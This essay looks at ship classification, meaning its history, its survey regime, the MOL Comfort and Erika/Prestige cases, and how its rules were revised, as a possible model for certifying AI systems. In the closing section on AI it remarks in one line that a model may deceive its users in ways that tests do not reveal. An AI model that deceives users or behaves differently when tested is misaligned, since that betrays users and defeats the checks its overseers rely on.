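# Ship classification as a model for certifying AI systems

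## How ship classification works

Ship classification is a system in which private bodies called classification societies write technical rules for ships, approve designs against those rules and inspect the ships at fixed intervals for as long as they trade. The largest societies include Lloyd's Register in London, Bureau Veritas in Paris, the American Bureau of Shipping in Houston and DNV in Oslo. A ship that meets a society's rules is "in class", and the society issues it a certificate of class. Nearly all large merchant ships have one. According to *Classification Societies in a Nutshell*, a short guide from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), the rules of IACS members cover more than 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage.

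Ship classification has drawn interest from outside shipping because insurers and governments have long trusted its private inspectors to assess large, dangerous machines. DNV, a classification society, now also sells assurance for artificial intelligence, and some proposals for outside audits of AI developers broadly resemble ship classification. The strength of the comparison depends on how classification works in practice.

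### From a coffee house to a rule book

Marine insurers in eighteenth-century London started ship classification. An underwriter, someone who agreed to bear part of the loss if a ship sank, had to set a premium while knowing little about the ship. The University of Oxford's *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd’s Register of Shipping* recounts that no single record of a ship's build and repairs existed, so the underwriter had to inspect the ship in person or rely on second-hand information that might be misleading.

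In 1760 customers of Edward Lloyd's coffee house, where underwriters and merchants did business, formed a society to collect information about the condition of ships. It employed retired sea captains to inspect and grade ships that called at 16 ports in the UK, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Our history*. The society's Register Book, which survives from 1764 onwards, graded each hull A, E, I, O or U, with A the best. Equipment had a separate mark, at first G, M or B for good, middling or bad, and later a number. By 1775 the best ships carried the grade A1, the source of the everyday expression, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Lloyd's Register Of Shipping*.

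According to Lloyd's Register's *Brief history*, subscriptions to the book funded the surveyors, and shipbuilders paid nothing for a listing. Underwriters held almost all the seats on the governing committee and fined any subscriber who showed the book to an outsider. So the people who stood to lose money on a bad ship ordered the inspections, paid for them and kept the results to themselves.

In 1797 the committee that ran the underwriters' register, the Green Book, decided that a London-built ship could stay in the first class for thirteen years, but an identical ship from another British port for only eight. Shipowners resented this and joined merchants in backing a rival register, the Red Book, which competed with the Green Book from 1799. By 1833 the Green Book was down to 163 subscribers and the Red Book to 75, and both were nearly out of money. They merged in 1834 under a committee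 of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners, and the combined register drew 721 subscribers. The University of Oxford case study concludes that competition had made classification less accurate. That may be right, but the subscription figures are evidence of lost confidence and only indirect evidence that ships were graded wrongly.

The merged society, Lloyd's Register, issued its first Rules for the Classification of Ships in the same year, as Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Safety at sea* notes. Surveyors could now judge a ship against published rules, which builders could read before starting work. Builders who followed the rules for wooden ships and let a surveyor visit during construction got fewer inspections afterwards and lower premiums. The register marked any other new ship "experimental", which made insurers nervous. Lloyd's Register issued 271 certificates in 1837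 and 1,206 in 1842.

The society also tried to make its surveyors more reliable, because subscribers had come to doubt their competence and honesty. Most earned £150 to £200 a year, when skilled city work paid about £50. They could not invest in a ship they inspected, and the society often moved them between ports to keep them from growing too close to local builders.

Other insurance markets copied the idea. Bureau Veritas opened in Antwerp in 1828 and the American Bureau of Shipping dates from 1862. DNV followed in 1864, after Norwegian insurance societies had adopted common rules for ship construction. Over time the societies dropped most of the grades. IACS's *Classification societies* (2022) describes the modern system, in which a ship either meets the society's rules or does not.

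IACS, the International Association of Classification Societies, began in 1968 with seven members and now has twelve. Most of the more than 50 organisations worldwide that say they offer some form of marine classification are not members. IACS members agree minimum technical requirements and write them into their own rules, and each may require more. A member must publish its rules, verify ships against them during construction and in service, and publish a register of the ships it classes. It must also hold an authorisation from a flag state, the country in which a ship is registered, and have no interests in firms that own, build, equip, repair or operate ships.

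IACS's *Charter* (2025) adds tests of size and competence. An applicant needs enough surveyors and research staff for its fleet. When it applies, no more than 20 of its ships or 3% of its fleet, whichever is fewer, may fall short of IACS resolutions, and it has three years to bring those ships into line. Three quarters of the voting members can suspend or expel a society, including for reasons unrelated to the quality of its surveys. They expelled the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and the charter now also allows action against a member if outside factors such as sanctions make its status a danger to the association.

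### From contract to certificate

The future owner of a bulk carrier, a ship for loose dry cargo such as grain or ore, signs a construction contract with a shipyard, and the two agree on which society will class the ship. The date of the contract can decide which rules apply. For example, IACS's common rules for the hulls of bulk carriers and double-hull oil tankers cover ships with construction contracts dated 1 April 2006 or later. The societies also revise their own rules regularly. DNV's *Now available* (2026) introduces the July 2026 edition of the society's rules, which came out as 92 documents after a hearing and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

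The yard then sends its drawings and supporting documents to the society for plan approval. The society's engineers check the strength of the hull against the rules, and the reliability of the propulsion, steering and power generation. They may run numerical simulations where the rule formulas are not enough. The engineers are checking somebody else's design, and IACS insists that class rules are not a design code and cannot serve as one. The distinction between checking a design and providing one was less clear in the nineteenth century, when the rules for wooden ships were so detailed that, according to the University of Oxford account, any competent carpenter could have built a seaworthy ship from them.

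Surveyors from the society attend during construction to check that the work matches the approved plans and follows the rules. Much of what they inspect will be hard to reach once the yard has closed up the structure and painted it. They also visit the factories that supply the steel, engine, generators and castings, and they attend the sea trials before delivery.

If the results are satisfactory, the yard or the owner applies for the certificate and the society assigns class. The certificate has an expiry date and a string of notations, which are codes for details such as the procedure the surveyors followed during construction, the type of service and, for some ships, the waters in which the ship may operate. An owner can ask for extra notations to show that the ship meets a voluntary standard above the minimum.

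Class rules generally do not cover crew numbers and qualifications, life-saving appliances, manoeuvring performance or spare parts. They also do not cover every piece of structure or equipment on board, so a ship can be "in class" without a society having checked everything.

### Five years in service

The certificate lasts five years, but the owner keeps it only if the ship undergoes a fixed programme of surveys. If the society classes the bulk carrier on 15 April 2027, the first cycle runs as follows.

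| Survey | When it falls for this ship | What the surveyor does |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | Between 16 January and 15 July of each year, 2028 to 2031 | Looks over the hull, machinery and equipment and witnesses some tests; takes from a few hours to a few days |
| Intermediate | Between 16 January 2029 and 15 July 2030 | Makes further checks on the structure; depending on the type and age of the ship, may need thickness measurements or a dry dock |
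| Bottom | Twice in the five years, at most 36 months apart | Examines the outside of the hull, in dry dock or afloat |
| Renewal, or "special" | Due by 15 April 2032; can begin at the fourth annual survey | Examines structure and main machinery extensively, with thickness measurements; can take several weeks |

Surveyors inspect boilers and the propeller shaft on separate schedules. Surveys become more rigorous as the ship ages, because an older hull has had more time to corrode and crack.

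Unlike the annual survey, the renewal survey has no three-month window after its due date. IACS's *Procedure for Suspension and Reinstatement or Withdrawal of Class* (2019) allows a society to grant up to three extra months in exceptional circumstances, such as a lack of dry-dock space. Before the society grants an extension, a surveyor must board the ship, carry out an annual survey, re-examine any outstanding repairs and complete as much of the renewal survey as practicable. The next five years still count from the original due date, so an owner gains nothing by repeated delay.

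IACS acknowledges that a surveyor may be on board only once in twelve months and cannot then scrutinise the whole structure or all the machinery. Surveyors therefore use guidelines based on past experience to focus on the parts most likely to corrode, carry high stress or show fatigue. For the rest of the year, the society relies on the owner, who has a duty to maintain the ship and report any damage that might affect its class. This is a weakness, because owners who skimp on maintenance have the most reason to keep quiet about it. The next survey limits how long they can hide the problem, provided that the surveyor inspects the affected parts.

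### When a surveyor finds corrosion

Suppose that at an intermediate survey in 2039, the surveyor finds from ultrasonic measurements that steel in one of the ballast tanks is thinner than the rules allow. (Ballast tanks hold seawater for stability, and seawater corrodes steel.) If the loss threatens the ship's strength or watertightness, the owner has to repair it promptly and thoroughly. Once the repair is done, the owner has no further obligation arising from the finding.

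In a milder case the surveyor may accept a temporary repair for a limited time. The society then imposes a condition of class, which requires the owner to replace the steel by, say, 30 September or face losing class. The bulk carrier can keep trading as a classed ship until then. Most defects do not justify laying up a ship at once, and conditions of class let a society still require their repair. For something trivial, such as a slight dent that does not affect overall strength, the surveyor only records a memorandum.

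If the work is not done by 30 September and the society has not agreed to postpone it, the society begins a suspension procedure. Societies treat missed surveys more harshly. If the owner had not completed the annual survey by 15 July, class would have lapsed automatically, unless a surveyor was already on board finishing it. A society can also suspend class if an owner overloads the ship, fails to call a surveyor after finding damage, or carries out major repairs without one.

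A suspended ship is out of class until the owner completes the overdue work and a surveyor verifies it. If the suspension lasts six months, the society withdraws class, though it may allow longer for a ship that is not trading. Among other allowances, IACS lets a ship with an overdue survey make a single voyage without cargo to a demolition yard if a surveyor finds it fit for the trip.

When the society suspends or withdraws a ship's class, it must tell the owner and the flag state in writing. It also publishes the decision on its website, sends it to shipping databases such as Equasis, and informs the ship's underwriters if they ask. The flag state then generally cancels the ship's legally required certificates for construction and equipment, so an overdue repair in one tank can leave the whole ship without them.

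### A design the rules do not cover

Class rules come largely from experience with earlier ships, so a new kind of ship is hard to classify. For much of the nineteenth century, Lloyd's Register waited for experience with new kinds of ships before writing rules for them. It listed its first two iron ships as "experimental" in 1838 and introduced special rules for iron ships only in 1855, based on the building techniques that had worked best. In 1863 it declined to class a steel-hulled ship because its surveyors distrusted the metal. By 1888, 90% of the ships it classed were steel.

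Early rules might have kept builders from improving a technology they were still working out. But waiting left insurers to guess about the ships already at sea, and critics complained of the delay. The society acted much sooner on diesel engines, publishing rules in 1914, when only 47 diesel ships existed or were under construction. Its surveyors had first consulted engineers, including Rudolf Diesel.

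The modern alternative is risk-based approval, in which the designer shows by analysis that an unfamiliar design is acceptably safe. IACS's *The Respective Roles of Classification Societies and Vetting Agencies* lists risk assessment of new designs among the ordinary work of class. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been moving in a compatible direction. Under its goal-based standards, governments set a safety goal and a designer may meet it with an alternative design that offers an equivalent level of safety. Details differ between societies and types of ship, but the general method goes like this:

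1. The designer describes the new feature and works out with the society which existing rules do not fit it, and what each of those rules is there to prevent.
2. Engineers and people with operating experience go through the design and list what could go wrong, with causes and consequences.
3. They estimate how likely each accident is and how much harm it would do, using data where there are any and expert judgement where there are none.
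4. They compare the result with a benchmark agreed in advance, often the risk on a conventional ship that meets the existing rules.
5. If the risk is too high, the designer changes the design or adds safeguards, and the team repeats the analysis.
6. The society approves the design, usually subject to tests, operating limits or extra surveys. Where the design also departs from legal requirements, the flag state has to accept it too.

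Suppose the owner of the bulk carrier wants to run it on hydrogen, but the society's rules for fuel systems cover only oil. Those rules exist mainly to prevent fires and explosions, so the new design must do the same. Hydrogen leaks and ignites more easily than oil, and the team identifies a leaking pipe joint in an enclosed room as the worst hazard. The estimated risk is higher than for an oil-fuelled engine room. The designer moves the tank to the open deck, puts the pipes inside a second wall and adds gas detectors that shut the supply valves. In a second analysis, the estimated risk is below that benchmark. The society approves the system on condition that surveyors test the detectors and valves every year.

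The method depends on how complete the list in step 2 is, because an analyst cannot estimate the risk of an accident that nobody on the team has thought of. For a truly new technology, the failure rates in step 3 may be little better than informed guesses. The benchmark helps somewhat, because "no worse than an ordinary ship" is easier to judge than "safe". The later surveys also help, because they show whether the safeguards work at sea. With experience, a society can turn what began as an exception into ordinary rules. For example, the July 2024 edition of DNV's rules added requirements for technologies such as hydrogen and carbon capture, according to DNV's *Now available* (2024).

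### Class and the law

The work described so far is part of the society's private role, in which it applies its own rules under an arrangement with the yard or the owner and issues its own certificate. The same society usually also has a public role on the same ship, which grew out of the private one.

Overloading sank many ships in the nineteenth century, including A1 ships. Lloyd's Register's rule of thumb for preventing it was three inches of freeboard, the height of the deck above the waterline, for every foot of depth in the hold. In 1874 the society made freeboard compulsory for ships on its register. The owners of one steamer sued after losing their classification, and they lost the case in 1878. Parliament wrote the society's rule into law in 1890 as the load line, and the government authorised Lloyd's Register and two other organisations to survey ships for it.

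The law of the sea makes each flag state responsible for safety on the ships that fly its flag. International conventions, most of them negotiated at the IMO, set the requirements for structure and stability, pollution, fire prevention, navigation equipment and escape after an accident. Many flag states lack the experience, staff or worldwide presence to inspect their own fleets, so they authorise classification societies to do it. An authorised society, called a recognised organisation, surveys the ship against the law and the flag state's instructions, issues the legally required ("statutory") certificates on the state's behalf and answers to the state for the work. In most cases it can also withdraw those certificates if the owner does not carry out a repair.

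The two roles overlap heavily in practice. Surveyors carry out class and statutory surveys together where possible, and when both cover the same item, such as the condition of the hull, the flag state can accept the class survey as evidence for its own certificate. IACS members generally refuse statutory work on ships they do not class, except for safety-management and security certificates, which a shipping company may prefer to arrange for its whole fleet.

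The main safety treaty, the Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS), obliges ships to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical requirements of a recognised classification society, or national standards that give equivalent safety. Governments have thus given legal force to thousands of pages of engineering rules that they did not write. In most cases, an owner must use a classification society but can choose which one.

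### Who pays and who relies on the certificate

The first Register Book was funded by the subscribers who read it. Today, the shipyard normally pays the classification society during construction, and the owner pays once the ship is in service. The society therefore earns its fees from the businesses it inspects.

Many people besides the shipowner rely on a ship's class without paying for it. Underwriters look at class when they insure a ship, lenders when they finance it and charterers when they hire it. Flag states and port inspectors also use it, and seafarers depend on it most directly. In the 1878 freeboard case, the judge held that "the chief duty of the Association is not to shipowners, but to the public". That was easier to say when the Association's income came from subscriptions. Those who supervise classification societies have to consider how the societies can stay independent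 when an unhappy owner can take the ship to another one.

According to IACS, the certificate attests only that the ship complies with the society's rules, and is not a warranty of safety, fitness for purpose or seaworthiness. IACS reasons that the society has no control over how the owner crews, operates and maintains the ship between surveys. This is a fair point, but it does not explain why a society should be unable to vouch for steel that its surveyor has just measured.

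The societies also claim more when they address the public. IACS's short guide says that long experience lets them "guarantee that ships sailing on our oceans today are safe", but the IACS charter declares that they are not guarantors of safety. The charter more accurately reflects the responsibility a society will accept, and courts have had to decide how much legal liability the societies still have.

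### The language of assurance

People often use four terms interchangeably when one organisation checks another. The broadest, conformity assessment, means any procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Plan approval and surveys are both forms of conformity assessment. A manufacturer's test of its own product can be too, so a buyer can't tell from the term alone who did the checking.

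In certification, an independent body assesses something and states in writing that it meets a set of requirements, as a classification society does when it issues a certificate of class. The certificate's value depends on those requirements, so an honest certificate may still be nearly useless if the standard is weak.

The IACS (2018) procedure for checking shipping companies' safety management defines an audit as "systematic and independent verification, through the collection of objective evidence". These auditors mostly examine how an organisation works, through its records, procedures and staff, whereas a surveyor inspects the ship itself, for example by measuring the steel in a ballast tank. A company can have excellent procedures and one badly corroded ship, so neither check replaces the other.

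Accreditation is formal confirmation by an authorised body that a certifier is competent and impartial. Under IACS's own quality scheme, each member society must run a quality management system that meets the scheme's requirements. An independent certification body, which must itself be accredited, audits that system. The auditors check whether the society trains and supervises the surveyor who inspects the bulk carrier's ballast tank, but they don't have to enter the tank themselves.

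Three features of ship classification are worth considering for AI certification. First, private bodies independent of the shipbuilders write detailed technical requirements, which insurers and governments then adopt. Second, designs that no existing rule covers can be approved based on an assessment of their risks. A large share of new AI systems may need this kind of approval. Third, ships are surveyed regularly, and a ship's certificate lapses if its owner misses a survey.

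## How class rules are written and checked: the loss of the MOL Comfort

Classification societies write the rules that they check ships against, so a ship can meet every rule and still be too weak if the rules are wrong. The container ship MOL Comfort may have been an example. It broke in two in the Indian Ocean on 17 June 2013, while classed by the Japanese society ClassNK.

### A ship that met the rules

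Mitsubishi Heavy Industries delivered the 316-metre ship in July 2008, the sixth of a series built to one design. According to the Committee on Large Container Ship Safety (2013), which Japan's transport ministry convened, the design met ClassNK's rules and the IACS requirements on which they were based. ClassNK completed the ship's five-yearly special survey on 29 May 2013, nineteen days before the accident, and made no remarks.

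The ship was registered in the Bahamas, whose investigators reconstructed the morning mostly from interviews with the crew. The ship's records, including the voyage data recorder, were lost with the ship. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Report of the investigation into the sinking of the “MOL Comfort”* (2015) describes a wind of 38 knots and waves of about six metres, which was rough but not unusual. At about 07:45 two large waves hit the port bow, and the officers on the bridge noticed that the front of the ship no longer lined up with the rest. Water soon began entering a hold amidships. All 26 crew left in a lifeboat and were picked up by another container ship. Shortly before noon the hull broke in two. The stern half sank ten days later, and the bow half caught fire under tow and sank on 10 July.

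Investigators had no wreck to examine, so they turned to the sister ships. Bahamian surveyors boarded one at Southampton within a week and found bent bottom plates. ClassNK then surveyed the others. On five of the six sister ships that Mitsui O.S.K. Lines operated, bottom plates had buckled, typically by up to 20 mm.

The maintenance records that the owner's side kept for the MOL Comfort mentioned similar dents from January 2010 onwards, one hold forward of where the ship broke, but no repairs. ClassNK's dry-dock surveys had recorded no such dents. Either the surveyors overlooked them or nobody thought them worth reporting to ClassNK.

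Before the cause was known, Mitsui O.S.K. Lines began taking the sister ships out of service in turn and having their hulls reinforced to about twice the required strength. The first three were ready by 10 August, less than eight weeks after the accident.

### Calculating the break

A ship's hull bends in waves like a long beam. Container ships nearly always "hog", meaning the middle arches upwards, stretching the deck and squeezing the bottom. Engineers measure the bending effect as a moment, in kilonewton-metres (kN-m). The hull collapses if the moment exceeds the hull's ultimate strength. Cargo and buoyancy produce part of the moment even in still water. Waves add to it, as does whipping, the vibration that runs through the hull after a wave slams into it.

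The Japanese committee's first calculation did not explain the loss. The committee estimated a total bending moment of 9.4 million kN-m on the hull, with 6.0 million from still water, 2.0 million from waves and 1.4 million from whipping. The hull's calculated strength was 14.0 million, so the estimated load was only 67% of what the ship should have withstood. The ship had also survived an estimated 10.0 million about three and a half years earlier.

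ClassNK then set up its own panel, which replaced the single best estimates with ranges. In its *Investigation Report on Structural Safety of Large Container Ships* (2014), the panel allowed for waves of 7.5 metres from straight ahead, steel weaker than average, and cargo heavier than shippers had declared, which could raise the still-water moment by 10%. Dents and leftover stress from welding could reduce the hull's strength by a further 4% and 5% respectively. With all these factors at the bad end of their ranges, the load was 13.8 million kN-m and the strength 13.0 million, so a break was possible, though the panel called the overlap between load and strength very narrow.

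In its final report, the Committee on Large Container Ship Safety (2015) accepted this approach and checked it with a further simulation.

| | Committee, 2013 | ClassNK, 2014 | Committee, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's speed | 17 knots | 17 knots | 15 knots |
| Wave height | 5.5 m | 7.5 m | 8 m |
| Wave direction | Off the port bow | Ahead | Ahead |
| Load against strength | 67% of calculated strength | Highest load 13.8 million kN-m, lowest strength 13.0 million | 87% of average strength |
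| Could the hull break? | No | Yes | Yes, if weaker than average |

These results show that the hull could have broken, but not why it did. In both later calculations, the hull breaks only if the waves were at least two metres higher than the weather data indicated. The data could be wrong by about that much, but the crew also reported waves of five to six metres. The Bahamas Maritime Authority seems right to have concluded that nobody could state the root cause with any certainty.

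The investigators were also not very independent. All nine members of ClassNK's panel sat on the government committee too, among them managers from the shipyard and the operator. These people had the data and expertise, but their employers had designed and run the ship. The Bahamian investigators left the structural analysis to them and made no design recommendations of their own.

### The gap in the rules

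Comparing the ship with others gives better evidence. ClassNK's panel examined seventeen large container ships, some of them designed to other societies' rules. It first applied S11, the IACS "unified requirement" that sets a minimum for longitudinal strength, and the MOL Comfort looked similar to the other ships by that measure.

The panel then modelled seven of the ships in more detail, adding the lateral loads from seawater pushing up on the bottom and containers pressing down on it. In this model, the MOL Comfort had only about 70% of the strength that a simpler method had given it, while the other six had 80% to 85% of theirs. In the committee's final simulations, three other ships also fared better than the MOL Comfort. In the same eight-metre waves, the load on them reached only 56% to 72% of their average strength.

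The explanation lies in the double bottom, two layers of plating with a space between them. Water pressure bends this structure upwards and squeezes the outer plates from side to side, while hogging squeezes them lengthways. A plate squeezed in both directions buckles sooner. Its resistance to lengthways pressure falls quickly once the sideways stress exceeds about 100 newtons per square millimetre, and the panel calculated a sideways stress of around 120 for the MOL Comfort in a severe loading condition. Once some plates buckle, the girders next to them carry more of the load and begin to yield, and the collapse spreads.

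ClassNK's rules checked the bottom structure against water pressure separately, and ClassNK relied on the general safety margin, whose size the rules had never stated, to cover any effect on the strength of the whole hull. That was reasonable for narrower ships. Wider ships are more stable and can sail with less ballast water in the double bottom, which leaves less weight to counter the upward pressure of the sea. This change in design used up the margin.

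The S11 formula for wave loads had a similar weakness. For the middle of a hogging ship, the formula is:

*M* = 0.19 × *C* × *L*² × *B* × *C*b

Here *L* is the ship's length and *B* its breadth in metres, *C*b measures how fully the hull fills a rectangular box, and *C* is a coefficient that depends on length. With *L* at 302, *B* at 45.6, *C* at 10.75 and *C*b at 0.6, the lowest value allowed, the formula gives the MOL Comfort a wave moment of about 5.1 million kN-m. The formula has no term for wave height, speed or whipping, and is based on past experience of damage and the assumption that captains avoid the worst seas. ClassNK's highest estimate for the day of the casualty was 7.2 million kN-m, including 3.1 million from whipping. The remaining 4.1 million is below the value the formula gives.

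The committee recommended three changes to the rules of ClassNK and IACS. Societies should account for lateral loads when they assess a hull's ultimate strength, and they should account explicitly for whipping. They should also set out the technical basis of their strength requirements, including the sea conditions they assume.

### From casualty to binding rule

IACS set up an expert group on container ships at the start of 2014, according to Seafarers' Rights International's *New IACS Unified Requirement (UR) for large container ships*. By June 2015 IACS had published two new unified requirements. S11A is a longitudinal strength standard only for container ships, with revised wave loads and a provision on lateral loads. S34 sets the loads that designers must use in finite element analysis, a computer method that divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the stress in each. Container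 ships of 290 metres or more need a whole-ship analysis, and those of 150 metres or more need a cargo-hold analysis.

ClassNK applied its own amended rules to ships contracted from 1 April 2016, as MarineLink's *ClassNK* reported. The IACS requirements took effect on 1 July 2016, three years and two weeks after the MOL Comfort broke.

It may be fairer to count from January 2007, when the container ship MSC Napoli suffered a similar failure in the English Channel, which was almost nine and a half years before the rule became binding. IACS told the IMO that work on S11A had begun after that failure. British investigators blamed the ship's design, not its condition or construction, according to the Department for Transport's *MAIB publishes MSC Napoli report* (2008). They also wanted classification societies to do more research on whipping. Mitsubishi delivered the MOL Comfort, which it had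 designed to ClassNK's 2005 rules, less than three months after the investigators' report came out.

Even then, IACS had not agreed how to calculate whipping. S11A requires each member to account for it using its own procedures, so two societies could reach different answers about the same hull. In 2015, The Maritime Executive's *IACS Update After MOL Comfort Investigation* reported IACS's warning that a common method would take time. ClassNK's amendments applied only to new contracts. For large container ships already in service, the committee had recommended inspecting the bottom plates for buckling.

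Governments were no quicker. In 2014 the Bahamas and Japan presented the committee's interim findings to the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, which acted only on the related issue of compulsory checks on container weights. When the two countries returned in June 2015 with the three recommendations, IACS could reply that S11A already addressed them, at least in part.

### Public goals for private rules

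ClassNK had written the rules, approved the design, surveyed the ship, investigated its loss and then amended the rules. For some other ships, governments now check the rules themselves. The IMO's goal-based standards for oil tankers and bulk carriers have five tiers:

1. Goals. Ships must be safe and environmentally friendly throughout their design life, if their owners operate and maintain them properly.
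2. Functional requirements. These turn the goals into more definite demands, such as a design life of at least 25 years in North Atlantic conditions.
3. Verification. Auditors compare a society's rules with the first two tiers.
4. Detailed rules, which the classification societies write.
5. Industry standards and working practices, for example in shipbuilding.

Governments set the first two tiers through the IMO and leave the engineering to the classification societies. Some proposals for AI divide the work similarly. Governments would set outcomes, and private verifiers would check whether they are met. The EU also leaves much of the detail of its AI Act to standards bodies.

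The legal basis is a SOLAS regulation in force since January 2012, according to IMO's *Goal-based standards*. The regulation applies to tankers and bulk carriers at least 150 metres long with building contracts dated 1 July 2016 or later. A classification society submits its rules and a self-assessment, and IMO's Secretary-General appoints an audit team. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Endorses Common Structural Rules* reports that member states nominated the experts for the first audits.

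These audits covered the twelve members of IACS. The auditors recorded non-conformities, where rules fell short of the standards, and lesser observations, and the societies responded with corrective action plans. According to an IMO circular, the Maritime Safety Committee considered the reports and plans together in 2016 and confirmed that all twelve sets of rules conformed, so the confirmation relied partly on plans to correct faults. Lloyd's Register had published its first rules in 1834, but the Secretary-General said in 2016, according to Ship Technology, that the IMO had never before directly overseen the societies' structural rules.

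It is hard to tell from twelve passes how demanding the audits were. IACS members share common rules for the hulls of these ships, so a mistake in those rules would probably affect all twelve, and outside auditors are a sensible protection against that. But the auditors compare rules with broad requirements such as adequate strength. Auditors reviewing S11 might have asked how it treated water pressure, or accepted that the safety margin covered it. They have had no reason to ask about S11A, because the IMO's standards do not cover container ships.

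### The 2009 competition case

IACS requirements apply to most of the world's fleet, so a society that cannot help write them is at a disadvantage. According to European Sources Online, the European Commission was concerned that IACS might have shut out competitors by preventing non-members from joining, taking part in its technical working groups and seeing the background documents to its resolutions.

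IACS disputed the Commission's preliminary assessment of May 2009 but offered commitments to settle the matter. IACS's *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification* states that the commitments are not an admission that it had broken competition law. The Commission made them binding on 14 October 2009. IACS had to adopt objective membership criteria and apply them uniformly, with clear deadlines for handling applications, suspensions and withdrawals. It also had to give non-members a place in its working groups and full access to technical resolutions and background documents, and to set up an independent appeal board. If IACS broke the commitments, the Commission could fine it up to 10% of turnover without proving a breach of competition law, according to Lloyd's List (2009). IACS had proposed that the commitments last five years (European Commission, 2009).

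Access to documents did not make the rules easy to write. The International Register of Shipping, a society outside IACS, said in MarineLink's *IRS Introduces Ship Construction Standards* (2015) that it was the only non-member society with flag-state authorisation that had submitted structural rules for the IMO's audits by the December 2013 deadline. It described considerable technical and commercial difficulties in doing so.

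The Commission's concern was competition, but the background documents also matter for safety, because an outsider who sees only a formula cannot judge whether it still suits current ship designs. More than five years after the commitments, the MOL Comfort committee still thought it necessary to ask for the assumptions behind S11. IACS did prepare a detailed technical background document for S11A, to publish on its website.

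### Which of these conditions exist for AI

The investigators of the MOL Comfort disagreed about the sea conditions and the cargo, but they agreed on how steel buckles. They could use settled physics to calculate the strength of a hull that lay 3,000 metres down and compare it with ships that had not failed. Nobody has a comparable theory for calculating a large AI model's behaviour from its design and training. Those who write rules or guidance for AI, including DNV, therefore have to rely much more on tests, and a model that passes may still behave differently in a situation that nobody tested.

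Structural failure is also easy to recognise. A hull breaks or holds, and a surveyor can measure a dent in millimetres. Some AI failures are nearly as clear, such as a missed tumour on a scan. But people disagree about what counts as an unfair decision or manipulative advice, and a model's tendency to deceive its users may not show up in a test. Rules for narrow AI uses are therefore easier to write than rules for general-purpose models.

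Shipping had several sources of casualty data: a flag state had a duty to investigate, five sister ships showed the same damage, and ClassNK's panel could study designs from competing shipyards. AI rule-writers have some comparable sources. Public databases collect reports of AI incidents, and some laws now require companies to report serious ones to the authorities, but developers rarely give outsiders enough internal data to repeat an analysis. AI investigators could have one advantage, because a developer that has kept the model and its logs can rerun the failed system thousands of times, which was impossible with a sunken ship. Outside investigators would need a right of access to do this.

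AI's pace of change is the greatest difficulty. The yard applied to ClassNK for the whole MOL Comfort series in 2005 and delivered another ship of the same type in June 2013. A rule that takes three years can still be useful when a design stays in production that long and each ship trades for decades. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a detailed rule based on one model's failure might arrive several generations late. Broad goals and functional requirements would stay current longer, and AI rule-writers could copy those tiers of the IMO's system most easily. But a general requirement for adequate strength would not have exposed the MOL Comfort's weakness, which lay in the detailed calculations.

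## Who pays when a certified ship fails: the Erika and the Prestige

A shipwreck can cause financial losses for many people who have no contract with the classification society, such as cargo owners and the towns along a polluted coast. Some of them have sued the society. The oil tankers Erika and Prestige sank less than three years apart. French courts convicted the Italian society RINA over the Erika and ordered it to pay damages, but Spain recovered nothing when it sued the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) in New York over the Prestige.

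### The Erika

The Erika, built in 1975, belonged to a Maltese company, Tevere Shipping, which left maintenance and certificates to a manager, Panship. RINA classed the ship and also inspected it for Malta, the flag state. RINA renewed the certificate of class in November 1999, according to legal scholar Jan De Bruyne's *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies* (2019).

A few weeks later the ship left Dunkirk for Livorno with 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. On 11 December its structure failed in bad weather in the Bay of Biscay, and it sank the next day about 30 nautical miles off Brittany. The oil fouled several hundred kilometres of coast, according to a case summary in the CML CMI Database.

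The French courts appointed experts to find the cause. ITIC, an insurer of shipping professionals, reports that they blamed severe corrosion inside the No. 2 ballast tanks. The corrosion was well beyond what a classification society should accept, and the experts thought RINA should have been able to detect it during its 1999 surveys. Their findings gave claimants very direct evidence linking the surveys to the sinking.

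In 2008 a Paris criminal court found RINA, the heads of Tevere and Panship, and Total, the oil company that had chartered the ship, guilty of causing pollution. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the convictions in 2010, and so did the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil and criminal court, on 25 September 2012. French criminal courts can award compensation to victims who join the case. The state, local authorities, environmental groups and individuals joined this one, and IOPC Funds (2019) puts their awards at €203.8 million. Of this, €165.4 million was for material damage, €34.1 million for moral damage and €4.3 million for harm to nature itself.

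The courts disagreed about who had to pay. A 1992 convention on oil pollution directs claims to the shipowner, limits the owner's liability, and protects certain others, including charterers, unless they acted recklessly and knew that damage would probably result. The first court held that none of the defendants could use this protection. The Court of Appeal allowed only Total to use it, but the Cour de cassation overturned that decision because the Court of Appeal had been wrong to find no recklessness in Total's own checks on the ship.

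The liability was joint and several, so a victim could collect the whole award from any one defendant. The award therefore does not show how much RINA itself paid. Four parties to the dispute later settled and withdrew all their claims against one another, according to IOPC Funds, which compensates victims of tanker spills.

Some in the shipping world disliked the final ruling. Two days after it, the Institut Français de la Mer's *Arrêt Erika* (2012) criticized the judges' "very French" reading of international law. It objected that they had applied a French statute instead of the international convention on pollution from ships, and had not followed the advocate general's advice. These are serious objections about which law governs a foreign ship outside territorial waters, but they do not affect the finding that RINA missed the corrosion.

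### The Prestige

ABS had classed the Prestige since its launch in 1976. In April and May 2001, ABS surveyors carried out the ship's fifth special survey in Guangzhou, China. ABS headquarters in Houston renewed the certificate on 24 May, when it had received a summary of the thickness measurements but not the full report. A surveyor in the United Arab Emirates completed the annual survey in May 2002 and kept the ship in class. On 13 November the ship's structure failed, and six days later it sank 140 miles off Spain. De Bruyne puts the spill at 64,000 tons and notes that Spain and Portugal had refused the leaking ship a sheltered place to pump off its cargo.

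Spain argued that the failure began at a wall of the No. 3 starboard tank, which could carry either cargo or ballast. Nobody inspected that tank at the 2002 survey. ABS rules were less strict for such tanks than for tanks used only for ballast.

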